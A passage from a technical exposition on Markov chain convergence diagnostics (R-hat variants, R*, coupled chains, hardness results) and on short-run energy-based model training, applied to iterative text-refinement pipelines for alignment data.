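where Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each round draws a new answer from the reference model, weighted by how well it compares with the current one. The aligned distribution is by definition the chain's equilibrium, so there is no acceptance step and no reverse proposal to calculate.

Convergence is geometric, with each round multiplying the distance from equilibrium by at most a constant c below 1. The constant depends on how far the comparisons are from being additive. If U(x, y) = g(x) + f(y), the term g(x) cancels in the normalisation, so the next answer does not depend on the current one. The chain then reaches equilibrium in one round, at the reward-tilted distribution with reward f and β = 1. In general, let u be the largest error of the best additive approximation to U. Koriyama and Liang prove that c = min(1 − e^(−2u), u). Strong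 preferences therefore do not slow convergence as long as they are consistent with a single reward.

In their example, three annotators rank three answers so that two thirds prefer answer 2 to answer 1, two thirds prefer 3 to 2, and two thirds prefer 1 to 3. U is the share of annotators who prefer the new answer minus one half, so it is 1/6 for a step in the preferred direction and −1/6 for a step against it. From answer 1, under a uniform reference, the next answer is 1, 2 or 3 with probability 33%, 39% or 28%. The additive error u is 1/6, so each round cuts the distance from equilibrium to at most a sixth of its previous value. By symmetry, the equilibrium is one third each. Even at equilibrium, moves from 1 to 2 are more common than moves from 2 to 1, so the chain violates detailed balance and no energy describes its transitions. It still has one equilibrium and converges to it within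 a few rounds. If U were 30 times larger, the chain would take the preferred step 99.3% of the time, cycling through the answers in a nearly fixed order, and the guaranteed bound on the fraction of the distance left after each round would rise to 0.99995.

When u is small, the first round gives approximately the same result as reinforcement learning with each answer's average preference as its reward. The second round adds the main effect of the inconsistencies, and later rounds change little. Koriyama and Liang conclude that two rounds may provide most of the benefit. In a simulation with 20 possible outputs, the equilibrium was consistent with their approximation.

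This does not support stopping ordinary refinement after two rounds. Any kernel can be written in their form by setting U(x, y) = log(P(x, y)/μ(y)), provided that both probabilities are positive, but a kernel that edits the current text is then extremely far from additive. Suppose a refining model returns each of two different answers unchanged half the time, the reference model would write either one from scratch with probability e^(−150), and refinement turns either one into the other with at most that probability. Then u is at least 74, and the theorem guarantees a factor per round no better than 1 − e^(−149).

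## Diagnostics developed for Markov chain Monte Carlo

When no theorem gives a useful mixing time, statisticians run the chain and examine its output. Most of their tests come from Bayesian statistics, where a chain moves through possible values of a model's parameters, such as how fast each patient in a trial absorbs a drug. The statistician knows the target distribution up to a constant and builds the kernel so that the target is its equilibrium. The chain needs little enough computation to run for thousands of steps, and each state is a list of numbers, so the statistician can compute averages and variances.

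Unlike a typical MCMC chain, a refinement chain has no known formula for its equilibrium, usually stops after a few rounds, and has texts as its states. Before applying most of the tests, a developer has to reduce each text to a numerical summary, such as its length or a judge's score. The tests also check only for convergence. That is enough in Bayesian work, where a correctly built chain can converge only to the target, but a refinement chain can converge to something else.

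### R-hat

The most widely used test compares several chains that start from different places. Gelman and Rubin proposed it in 1992, and it is now the main convergence check in most Bayesian software. Suppose there are several chains, each with N draws of one summary. Let W be the average of the variances within the chains, and let B be the variance of the chain means. By the law of total variance, the variance of all the draws pooled together is about W + B. R-hat is the ratio of the pooled standard deviation to the within-chain standard deviation:

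R-hat = √((W + B)/W).

If all the chains sample the same distribution, their means differ only by chance. The differences shrink as the chains get longer, so R-hat approaches 1. If each chain stays in its own region, W leaves out the variation between regions and R-hat stays above 1. Older versions of the formula multiply the W in the numerator by (N − 1)/N, which makes little difference for long chains.

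This invented example has five draws per chain. Adding 5 to every value in the mixed version of chain 2 gives the unmixed version.

| Chain | Draws | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | 4, 7, 5, 8, 6 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Chain 2, mixed case | 8, 5, 7, 4, 7 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Chain 2, unmixed case | 13, 10, 12, 9, 12 | 11.2 | 2.7 |

W is 2.6 in both cases. In the mixed case, the means differ by 0.2, so B = 0.2²/2 = 0.02 and R-hat is 1.004. In the unmixed case, the means differ by 5.2, so B = 13.52 and R-hat is √6.2 = 2.49. Each chain looks stable by itself, so the problem can be seen only by comparing the two.

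The result for the mixed chains is also a little lucky. Ordinary R-hat needs long chains, because the mean of five independent draws still has a fifth of the variance of a single draw. Even perfectly mixed chains of this length would typically give an R-hat of about √1.2 = 1.10.

### Splitting, ranks and folding

Chains can have the same mean while all of them are still drifting. Suppose two chains both produce 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9. Their means are equal, so B = 0 and R-hat is 1. The standard remedy is to split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains. The four halves have means of 2, 8, 2 and 8 and a variance of 1 each, so B = 12 and R-hat is 3.6.

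Extreme values can also make R-hat misleadingly low. If the last draw of chain 1 in the unmixed example were 1,000 instead of 6, W would rise to about 98,800 and R-hat would fall from 2.49 to 1.09, although the chains would be no better mixed. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) proposes replacing each value with its rank among all the draws, then converting the ranks to the values they would have in a normal distribution. Using the ranks alone, R-hat for this example is 1.27, which again indicates poor mixing.

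Ranking the draws does not help when the chains have the same centre but different spreads. This happens if one chain stays near the middle of the distribution and never visits the tails. Vehtari and colleagues therefore also compute R-hat on folded draws, which are the draws' distances from the overall median, and report the larger of the two values. They tested this on four simulated chains of 1,000 draws, one with a third of the variance of the others. In 1,000 repetitions, the older R-hat stayed well below 1.1, while the new version detected the problem.

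Even this version compares only two averages, so distributions that share both can still pass. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, constructed such a case from an exponential and a uniform distribution. Their alternative, local R-hat, replaces each draw with the answer to a yes-or-no question, "is the value at most x?", and computes R-hat on the answers. For two long chains in which the shares of yes answers are p₁ and p₂, it is

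R(x) = √(1 + (p₁ − p₂)² / (2[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)])).

The largest value over all x exceeds 1 whenever the chains' distributions differ, and in simulations it detected the difference between the exponential and uniform chains. But the excess over 1 can be small. If 30% of one chain's draws and 50% of the other's are below x, R(x) is only 1.02. For a yes-or-no feature of a text, two chains can therefore differ by 20 percentage points while R-hat looks close to 1.

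### Thresholds and effective sample size

Gelman and Rubin originally accepted R-hat values up to 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01. They found that R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before convergence, for example when all the chains first move to the centre of the distribution and only later spread out. An R-hat of 1.01 means B is about 2% of W, so the standard deviation of the chain means is about 14% of that within a chain.

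Whether a mixed chain can reach that threshold depends on how much information it contains. Successive draws resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may determine an average no better than 50 independent draws would. The number of independent draws that would give the same precision is the effective sample size (ESS). For a chain at equilibrium,

ESS = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρ_t is the correlation between draws t steps apart. In the two-state example of objectionable content, ρ_t = 0.3^t, so 1,000 rounds are worth about 538 independent draws. For the lecturing tone, ρ_t = 0.95^t, and the same 1,000 rounds are worth only 26.

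In a mixed chain, B/W is about one divided by the chain's ESS, so R-hat reaches 1.01 at an ESS of about 50 per chain. Vehtari and colleagues ask for an average ESS of at least 50 in each half-chain, or 400 in total for four chains. Moins and colleagues calculated that four converged chains would exceed 1.01 at a given x 4% of the time with a total ESS of 400, but 57% of the time with 100 and 80% with 50. The threshold also needs to be looser when there are more chains. With 100 chains and the same total ESS of 400, a 5% false alarm rate requires a threshold of 1.14. For the largest value over all x, Moins and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.02 with four chains.

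Effective sample size (ESS) describes the precision of an average over a chain that has converged. It can be far too high when calculated from a single chain stuck in one region. Vehtari and colleagues combine information from all the chains, and if the chains are stuck in different regions, their estimate falls to roughly the number of regions found. ESS can also differ between the middle and the tails of a distribution, so they calculate it separately for the 5% and 95% quantiles. A refinement pipeline that keeps one final text from each independent chain has no correlated draws to correct for, but every text may come from a distribution still far from equilibrium, and averaging more such texts does not reduce the resulting bias.

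### Many short chains

Graphics processors can run thousands of chains at once, so a statistician may want to discard a long warm-up and keep only one draw from each chain. *Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary R-hat then indicates a problem when there is none. In one of its examples, 512 chains reached the desired accuracy after a single draw each, yet R-hat could remain above 1.01 after 1,000 further draws per chain.

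Ordinary R-hat combines two sources of variation between chain means. One is the chains' different starting points, whose effect disappears as the warm-up gets longer. The other is chance within each run, which only a longer sampling phase averages out.

Margossian and colleagues separate them by starting M chains from each of several points and running all the chains independently. They call each group with a common start a superchain. Averaging over a superchain divides the chance variation by M but leaves the effect of the start intact. With one draw per chain and many superchains, the statistic approaches

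nested R-hat = √(1 + 1/M + V_start/V_chance).

Here V_start is the variance across starting points of the expected value after the given number of steps. V_chance is the average variance among chains that share a start. The formula holds for any kernel and any number of steps, even when the chains are far from equilibrium. The developer chooses a tolerance τ for the ratio V_start/V_chance and accepts the run if nested R-hat is at most √(1 + 1/M + τ).

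This design suits a short refinement run better than ordinary R-hat because it needs only the last state of each chain. In the two-state examples, V_start/V_chance after four rounds is 0.00005 for objectionable content and 0.51 for the lecturing tone. With 128 chains from each draft and τ = 0.0001, the threshold is about 1.004. Objectionable content would just meet this threshold, while the lecturing tone would exceed it with a value of 1.23.

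These figures assume an unlimited number of drafts, and real estimates are noisy. With 16 starts of 128 chains each, the statistic would exceed the 1.004 threshold about 44% of the time even for perfectly mixed chains, because the chance variation between superchain averages is much larger than the tolerance. Averaging the statistic over several successive steps reduces the noise. How the chains are divided also matters. With only two starts, the superchain averages can easily be close by chance early on, while with 1,024 starts of two chains each, chance variation dominates the statistic near equilibrium. For 2,048 chains, Margossian and colleagues recommend between 8 and 256 starts.

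They tested the 16-by-128 design on six targets. On five, the errors were about the size expected from chains at equilibrium once nested R-hat came close to 1. The sixth target had two well-separated peaks, and the chains could not cross between them. Nested R-hat stayed large on that target even after 1,000 steps.

### Training a classifier to tell chains apart

All these versions of R-hat compare chains on one number at a time unless the user extends them. They can therefore miss a difference between two chains with the same distributions of length and politeness, such as when long answers are polite in one chain and rude in the other. In *R∗*, Lambert and Vehtari (2020) test for differences of any kind by training a classifier to guess which chain produced each draw. They train on 70% of the draws and measure accuracy on the rest. If the chains have mixed, the classifier can do no better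 than chance. The statistic R* is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy of random guessing, so with four chains an accuracy of 40% gives an R* of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6.

With two chains and independent draws, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the chains' distributions, so its R* is 1 + d. A trained classifier can do no better on average, so R* − 1 is a lower bound on d, apart from sampling error. A weak classifier can miss a real difference between the chains.

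In one experiment, Lambert and Vehtari compared R* and R-hat on chains whose states were categories instead of measurements. They generated a random table of transition probabilities among 20 states and ran three chains with it. A fourth chain used either the same table or a different random one with a different equilibrium. They repeated the comparison 40 times at each of several chain lengths. When the fourth chain had its own table, R* was above 1 in every repetition with 5,000 or more draws per chain. R-hat, even when computed with ranks and folding, indicated convergence whether or not the tables matched.

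A likely explanation is that the states were numbered arbitrarily. R-hat compares the chains' average labels and their average distances from the middle label, and these can be nearly the same across chains even when the probabilities of individual states differ greatly. A developer who numbered types of answer from 1 to 20 and ran R-hat on the numbers could miss differences for the same reason. The result comes from one pair of random tables, and Lambert and Vehtari call for further tests before concluding that R* is better on large discrete spaces. The experiment also used chains with different equilibria, so it measured sensitivity to a lasting difference, not to slow mixing.

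Like R-hat, R* misses drift that all the chains share, because the classifier cannot tell the chains apart. Lambert and Vehtari therefore recommend splitting each chain in half here too. In one test, the correlation between two quantities changed over time while each quantity's distribution stayed fixed, and split R* detected the change but split R-hat did not. R* also tends to err towards reporting a problem, because neighbouring draws from a slow chain end up in both the training and test sets and make the chain easier to recognise.

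### Coupled chains

A large R-hat is evidence that chains disagree, but a small one does not say how close they are to equilibrium. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, estimate an upper bound on the total variation distance itself. Their method runs two copies of a chain, one of them L steps ahead of the other:

1. Draw a starting state X₀ and run the first copy alone for L steps, to X_L.
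2. Draw a starting state Y₀ for the second copy from the same starting distribution.
3. Advance both copies together, using shared random numbers, so that X_t is always paired with Y_(t−L).
4. Record the meeting time τ, the first step t after L at which X_t = Y_(t−L). From then on, the copies move as one.
5. Repeat the whole procedure many times.

The shared random numbers must leave each copy, viewed alone, with the correct transition probabilities. In the two-state chain, an objectionable answer stays objectionable with probability 0.4, and an acceptable one becomes objectionable with probability 0.1. Each round, both copies use the same number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a copy's next answer is objectionable if u is below that copy's probability of an objectionable answer. If the copies are in different states, they stay apart only when u falls between 0.1 and 0.4, so they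 meet with probability 0.7 each round. With independent random numbers, that probability would be 0.58.

The bound follows from comparing the chain with later versions of itself. Let μ_t be the distribution after t steps and π the equilibrium. The chain gets from μ_t to π through μ_(t+L), μ_(t+2L) and so on, so the distance from μ_t to π is at most the sum of the distances between neighbours in this sequence. X_(t+L) has distribution μ_(t+L) and Y_t has distribution μ_t, so the distance between these two distributions is at most the probability that the copies have not yet met. Adding up these probabilities gives

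‖μ_t − π‖ ≤ E[max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉)],

where E is the average over repetitions and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose five repetitions with L = 5 give meeting times of 7, 8, 10, 12 and 18. At t = 5, the rounded terms are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the estimated bound is 3/5 = 0.6. At t = 8, only the last repetition contributes, and the estimate is 0.2. It falls to zero at t = 13. At t = 0, the estimate is 1.6, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1.

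A longer lag gives a tighter bound because the sum has fewer terms. In the two-state examples, all the quantities have exact values, so the bounds after four rounds can stand next to the true distances:

| Feature taken alone | True distance | Bound with L = 1 | Bound with L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectionable content | 0.0061 | 0.0070 | 0.0064 |
| Lecturing tone | 0.57 | 3.39 | 0.60 |

Either lag works for the fast feature. For the slow feature, a lag of 1 gives no information, while a lag of 100 comes close to the true value but requires 100 extra rounds per repetition. Biswas and colleagues suggest starting with L = 1 and raising it until the bound at t = 0 is close to 1.

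The method needs no formula for the target, and the states need not be numbers. Biswas and colleagues applied it to a grid of 1,024 sites, each with one of two values. Users of such samplers often judge convergence by watching a single summary level off. *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), a tutorial on coupled chains, cites an application to phylogenetic inference, where each state is a tree of evolutionary descent. In principle, lagged couplings could also apply to refinement. In practice, this is difficult because the copies must become identical, and two long answers rarely match word for word unless the shared randomness is very well designed. Sana and colleagues had the same difficulty with their linked chains on RoBERTa at low temperatures.

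The best choice of shared randomness for a single step is a maximal coupling, which makes the copies land on the same state as often as their transition probabilities allow. Biswas and colleagues' procedure for this requires computing the probability that each copy would make a proposed move. When a refinement round includes a hidden critique, that probability is the intractable sum over critiques from the previous section. A developer could still share random numbers token by token, which is valid, but the copies would usually meet less often.

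The bound also depends on averages over a finite number of repetitions, and rare long meeting times can dominate them. Biswas and colleagues show this with a target that has two separate peaks and a chain that starts near one of them. With a lag of 1, the copies met quickly near the closer peak in all 1,000 repetitions, so the estimated bound fell quickly and gave no warning that the chain had hardly visited the other peak. When they used 5,000 or more repetitions, a copy sometimes crossed to the other peak before meeting its partner, which produced far longer meeting times and a much larger bound. A lag of 18,000 gave consistent answers with 1,000 repetitions.

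### Couplings that use the target

Total variation is one of several measures of distance between distributions. Corenflos and Dau (2025), in *General Coupling-Based f-Divergence Diagnostics for Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, extend the coupling approach to f-divergences, a family that includes total variation and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each member has the form

D_f(π‖μ) = Σ_x μ(x) f(π(x)/μ(x)),

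where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation, for instance, uses f(t) = |t − 1|/2.

Their method starts an even number of chains from a known distribution μ₀. Each chain receives a weight proportional to γ(x)/μ₀(x), where x is its starting state and γ is the unnormalised target density. The weighted chains therefore represent the target even at the start. The chains then run in coupled pairs. When two partners reach the same state, each takes the average of their weights. The algorithm then shuffles the partners among the pairs that have met. The more uneven the weights are, the further the unweighted chains may be from the target. The average of f over the rescaled weights gives the estimated bound.

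Suppose four chains have weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying by four gives 1.6, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.8, and the distances of these values from 1 give a total variation estimate of (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2)/8 = 0.2. If the first two chains meet, each takes a weight of 0.25 and the estimate falls to 0.05. If the other two then meet, it falls to zero. Four chains are far too few in practice, since the estimate is guaranteed to be an upper bound only as the number of chains grows.

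The estimate never rises from one step to the next and doesn't require choosing a lag. It is more conservative than the lagged bound of Biswas and colleagues. In a Gaussian example where Corenflos and Dau could calculate the exact divergence, the method generally overstated it, and the error grew with the number of chains.

For ordinary refinement, the obstacle is γ, because nobody has a formula for the chain's equilibrium distribution, but there is one for samplers that target a reward-tilted distribution. If their first drafts come from the reference model p, then γ(y)/μ₀(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/p(y) = exp(r(y)/β), so the starting weights depend only on each draft's reward.

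This formula cannot test whether an ordinary refinement chain reaches the reward-tilted target, because the method assumes that the target is the kernel's equilibrium. After the start, the weights change only when chains meet, and meetings depend only on the kernel. The estimate would therefore fall to zero for any chain whose copies keep meeting, including one that converges to a completely different distribution.

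### Agreement without convergence

Chains that all start in the same region can pass every comparison between chains before any of them has converged, because a test can detect dependence on the start only if the starts differ in the relevant respect. Suppose every first draft has a plain tone. Under the two-state kernel, the share of lecturing answers after four rounds is about 15% whichever draft the chain starts from, compared with 80% at equilibrium. V_start is zero because the drafts do not differ in tone, so nested R-hat does not detect the problem.

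For this reason, statisticians try to start their chains from points more widely spread than the target. Margossian and colleagues calculated how much spread is enough when both the target and the starting distribution are normal. Suppose the average starting point is four standard deviations from the target's mean, each superchain has 16 chains, and the user accepts a between-to-within variance ratio of 0.1. The starting points then need about 30 times the target's variance for a pass to guarantee that the squared bias is below 2% of the target's variance. Drafts sampled from one model with one prompt may be much less varied than the equilibrium, so the developer may have to add deliberately different ones.

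The number of starts matters as well as their spread. If 5% of possible drafts lead to a separate region that chains rarely leave, four random drafts all miss it with probability 81%, 16 drafts with probability 44% and 64 drafts with probability 4%. Running more chains from the same drafts does not lower these probabilities.

### The difficulty of certifying convergence

A better statistic cannot remove the problem in general. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) proves that testing convergence is computationally hard for every possible diagnostic. The diagnostic receives the chain's complete rule, as a circuit that computes the next state from the current state and some random bits. It also receives a time t and a correct upper limit on the mixing time.

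The tester's task is deliberately easy. It must accept if the chain is clearly closer than 1/4 to equilibrium at time t, and reject if the chain is still clearly further away than 1/4 at some multiple of t. In the cases between, either answer is acceptable. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove three results:

- If the question concerns one given starting state, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in a class called statistical zero knowledge, which computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution.
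- If it concerns the worst starting state, the problem is coNP-hard, so an efficient solution would imply P = NP.
- If there is no limit on the mixing time and t may be exponentially large, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

Checking convergence from a given start is at least as hard as deciding whether two sampling programs have similar or very different output distributions. Suppose one program outputs all strings of 100 bits with equal probability, and another outputs only a random half of them, also with equal probability. The total variation distance between their outputs is 1/2, but samples from either program look like random strings. Telling them apart from samples alone requires seeing repeated strings, which takes on the order of 2^50 draws. Access to the programs' code may help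 in particular cases, but no known efficient method works for all of them.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't imply that any particular refinement chain is hard to test. Some chains, such as the two-state examples, are easy to analyse completely. The difficulty comes from covering every possible property of the state at once. For a single yes-or-no property chosen in advance, running 1,000 chains from each of two drafts is enough to estimate the difference in the property's probability between the drafts with a standard error of at most about 0.022, however many texts are possible.

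## Experiments on energy-based models trained with short runs

A refinement pipeline trains a model on the output of a chain that may be far from equilibrium. Researchers have studied a similar practice in energy-based models, which generate images, protein sequences and other data by running a Markov chain. Each training update uses samples from the chain, and developers often stop the chain after 10 to 100 steps to save time. Each step takes little compute, so several groups have run trained models' chains for thousands of steps longer and examined the resulting samples.

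### Why training needs samples from the model

An energy-based model gives each possible output x an energy U(x; θ), usually computed by a neural network with weights θ, and a probability of

p(x) = exp(−U(x; θ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training adjusts θ to raise the average log probability of the data. The log probability of x is −U(x; θ) − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is minus the model's average of ∂U/∂θ. The gradient of the average log probability is therefore a difference of two averages:

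gradient = E_model[∂U/∂θ] − E_data[∂U/∂θ].

Each update lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's samples. Suppose there are only two outputs, A with energy 0 and B with energy θ. Then ∂U/∂θ is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the gradient is the model's share of B minus the data's share. If 30% of the data are B and θ starts at 0, the model's share is 50% and the gradient is 0.2. Training raises θ to about 0.85, where the model's share of B is also 30%.

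The formula gives the model's share directly when there are only two outputs, but for images the developer has to estimate the model's average from samples. If the samples come from another distribution, such as the K-step distribution of an unconverged chain, training balances the data against that distribution instead.

For images, the usual sampler is Langevin dynamics:

x_(t+1) = x_t − (ε²/2) ∂U/∂x + ε z_t.

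Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the energy and adds Gaussian noise z_t. If ε is small enough, the chain's equilibrium distribution is close to p. Gibbs sampling instead redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others, much as the chain on BERT redraws one hidden token at a time.

The developer also chooses whether the chains start from random noise, from training data (a method called contrastive divergence) or from where they stopped at the previous update. Chains of the last kind, called persistent chains, take few steps per update but accumulate many over training.

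### Realistic images from a wrong equilibrium

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks as energy functions on handwritten digits, flowers, faces and small photographs. At every update, the MCMC chains started from uniform noise and ran for 100 steps. After training, the same 100 steps turned fresh noise into realistic and varied images.

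Longer runs on the same kind of energy function did not produce realistic images. In the flower experiment, Nijkamp and colleagues started the chains from real photographs and added a Metropolis accept-or-reject step, which removes the error caused by a finite step size. The photographs gradually turned into oversaturated images with much lower energy. Long runs on several models published by other groups, including one trained on ImageNet, also produced unrealistic images. The energy function therefore assigned most of its probability to images unlike the data, and Nijkamp and colleagues conclude that it is not even an approximate density for the data. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) draws the same conclusion about models trained with very short chains.

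This is a strong test because the chains started from real photographs, which are samples from the data distribution they were supposed to converge to. If that distribution had been the chains' equilibrium, further steps would have left it unchanged, and the images would have stayed realistic however long the chains ran. Slow mixing therefore can't explain the result.

Developers often monitor the difference in average energy between the data and the samples, which should be zero for a perfect model with a perfect sampler. In these experiments, the difference came close to zero after only a few updates whether or not the chains converged, so it could not be used to detect a failure to converge. This happens because training can adjust the energy until chains started from noise reach the same energy level as the data in 100 steps, even if longer chains would reach much lower energies.

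### Why extra steps did not improve mixing

Training achieves this by changing the size of the energy's gradients. Let v be the average size of ∂U/∂x along a chain, so that a step moves the image by about r = (ε²/2)v. Nijkamp and colleagues found that, when the noise is low and the chains start from random images, training adjusts v until

r × L ≈ R,

where L is the number of steps and R is the average distance from a noise image to a real one. If R is 50 units, a model trained with 100 steps moves about 0.5 units per step, and a model trained with 200 steps moves about 0.25. Both take a nearly straight path from noise to an image. The additional steps divide the same journey into smaller pieces, so the chain explores no more than before.

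Measurements in a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, are consistent with this. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained separate models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 5 to 100 steps. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones.

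| Steps in training | Average gradient | Steps × gradient | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.78 | 38.9 | 213 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 38.5 | 183 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 44.0 | 92 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 48.5 | 68 |
| 75 | 0.65 | 48.8 | 65 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49.0 | 64 |

The number of steps rises by a factor of 20, while the product of steps and gradient rises by only about a quarter. Image quality improves considerably, although part of the improvement may come from training the models with more steps on data with less added noise.

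The finished images still depended on the starting noise. As the team gradually changed one noise image into another, the resulting face changed smoothly from one person to another. The team could also search for starting noise that led to a given real photograph. On faces, these reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.027 per pixel, compared with 0.034 for a variational autoencoder, a type of model designed to reconstruct its inputs. The search would fail on a chain that had mixed, because the final image would carry no information about the starting noise.

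The companion paper treats this dependence as useful. It recommends keeping the 100-step sampler and discarding the energy function. It calls the combination "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" but still a valid generator, because its output matches the data on certain average features. A developer who only wants images can accept that, but in alignment data the same dependence would carry the first draft's faults into the training set.

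### Training with chains that did converge

Image quality is partly a matter of judgement, so Nijkamp and colleagues repeated the comparison on two-dimensional distributions whose true densities they could plot. With 100-step chains started from noise and ε = 0.01, the short-run samples had roughly the right distribution, but the learned density was concentrated in a few sharp peaks. With persistent chains, 500 steps per update and ε = 0.125, the learned density was close to the truth. The two set-ups differ in starting point, length and noise, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

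Too little noise makes Langevin dynamics behave like gradient descent, which moves towards the nearest energy minimum. Nijkamp and colleagues recommend setting the noise level ε close to the standard deviation of the data in its narrowest direction, which was 0.15 in the two-dimensional tests. For images of 32 by 32 pixels with values from −1 to 1, about 0.015 worked. With much less noise, training with persistent chains flattened the energy towards a constant, which was a different failure from the one seen with chains started at noise.

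With properly tuned noise, training from random images took about 20,000 steps per update to converge, 200 times as many as the short runs. Persistent chains reduced this to 500 steps. The team stored 10,000 images and advanced 100 of them at each update. They had to use a simpler optimiser than the usual Adam, which interfered with convergence. Long runs on the resulting models produced realistic images, which the paper reports as the first such result for a convolutional energy function.

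This success falls short of full convergence. Nijkamp and colleagues count long runs from data or persistent starts as approximate equilibrium samples even when the chains cannot cross between different types of image. A long run that stays realistic shows that the energy is sensible near where the run started, but the model could still have the wrong proportions of each image type, such as far too many red flowers.

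### Models that encode their training length

Proportions are easier to check on handwritten digits. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, studied an older and simpler type of energy-based model. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units v_i, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h_a. Its energy is

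E(v, h) = −Σ v_i w_ia h_a − Σ b_i v_i − Σ c_a h_a,

where the w_ia are connection weights and the b_i and c_a are biases. Because there are no connections within a layer, Gibbs sampling can redraw a whole layer at once.

The team used nine datasets, including digits, clothing, faces and human genomes. In the main experiments, every chain started from a random configuration at each update and ran for k steps, where k was 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000. Training lasted about 200,000 updates. The team saved copies of each model during training and sampled from them for up to almost 200,000 steps, again from random starts. They compared the samples with the data on several measures, such as the correlations between pixels and how often a sample's nearest neighbour was real or generated.

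After enough training, the samples were best when the number of sampling steps was about equal to k, the number used in training. A model trained with k = 10 gave its best digits after about 10 steps, and a model trained with k = 500 after about 500. Further steps made the samples worse. The same pattern appeared on the other datasets. Decelle and colleagues describe the models as memorising k.

For example, one model trained with k = 100 produced clear digits in fair proportions after 118 steps, but after nearly 200,000 steps almost every sample was a vertical 1. Each 1 was well formed, so inspecting images one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Chains that started from real digits also ended with almost all 1s. The two sets of chains agreed and no longer depended on their starting points, but their shared distribution was wrong.

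### Autocorrelation and the two-start check

To explain these results, Decelle and colleagues estimated the mixing time in two ways. One used the autocorrelation ρ(t), which also appears in the formula for effective sample size. They computed it from the visible units' deviations from their long-run averages, fitted exp(−t/t_α) to it up to a constant factor, and used t_α as the time scale.

In the lecturing-tone example, ρ(t) = 0.95^t, so t_α is 19.5 rounds. Closing 99% of the gap to equilibrium takes 90 rounds, or 4.6 times t_α. A chain generally needs a few multiples of t_α to reach equilibrium, and the multiple depends on where it starts and how close it has to get.

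The autocorrelation is reliable only if the chain is at equilibrium. Decelle and colleagues discarded about 10,000 steps before measuring it and took the long-run averages from a run of 100,000 steps. This worked for their best model, but most of the models trained with small k relaxed too slowly, so autocorrelation is hardest to measure in the models that most need checking.

For the other estimate, the team ran one set of chains from random configurations and another from real data. They computed a quality score for both sets at each step and recorded when the two scores reached the same constant value. This method doesn't require chains that are already at equilibrium, and it compares chains that start with no structure to chains that start with the structure the model should reproduce.

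Both times grew during training. On the digits, the mixing time exceeded 10 steps after about 1,000 updates, 500 steps after about 10,000 updates and 10,000 steps after about 100,000 updates. In models trained with each of these values of k, the peak in quality near k appeared after roughly the same number of updates as it took the mixing time to exceed k. This agreement across three values of k is good evidence that the peak comes from stopping the chains too early.

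Mixing slows because learning separates the probability into clusters, and the chain rarely moves between them. Süleymanoğlu (2026), in *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models*, proves that Gibbs sampling at a fixed temperature freezes in the extreme case where the inputs to the units grow without limit. But some restricted Boltzmann machines can mix quickly. *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* (2026) proves that, if the biases are not negative and every nonzero weight exceeds some positive constant, the mixing time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of units. With negative weights, the mixing time can grow exponentially.

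The two-start check can also help test whether the data distribution is the chain's equilibrium, if the developer looks at the whole curve from the data start as well as the point where the two curves meet. If the data distribution is the equilibrium, the curve from the data start stays flat from the beginning. If that curve moves, the chain is leaving the data distribution, and in principle a single step from the data can reveal this before the chain converges. A flat curve over a short run does not show that the data distribution is the equilibrium, because a very slow chain can also produce one.

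### Why likelihood misled

Before this work, researchers mostly judged restricted Boltzmann machines by their log-likelihood, the average log probability of the data that training is meant to raise. Decelle and colleagues compared three models trained with ten steps per update, and the likelihoods gave a poor guide to the samples:

| Start of training chains | Likelihood of the data | Samples from a random start |
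|---|---|---|
| Training data | High | No digits, even after 100,000 steps |
| Previous update | As high as with 10,000-step training | Digits only after a very long run, with too many 0s |
| Random | Low | Good digits after 10 steps, later too many 1s |

Likelihood depends on the model's equilibrium distribution, but the samples depend on where the chain is when the run ends. A model can assign high probability to the training digits even if its chain can't reach them from a random start in a practical number of steps. A chain can also produce good digits on its way to a poor equilibrium.

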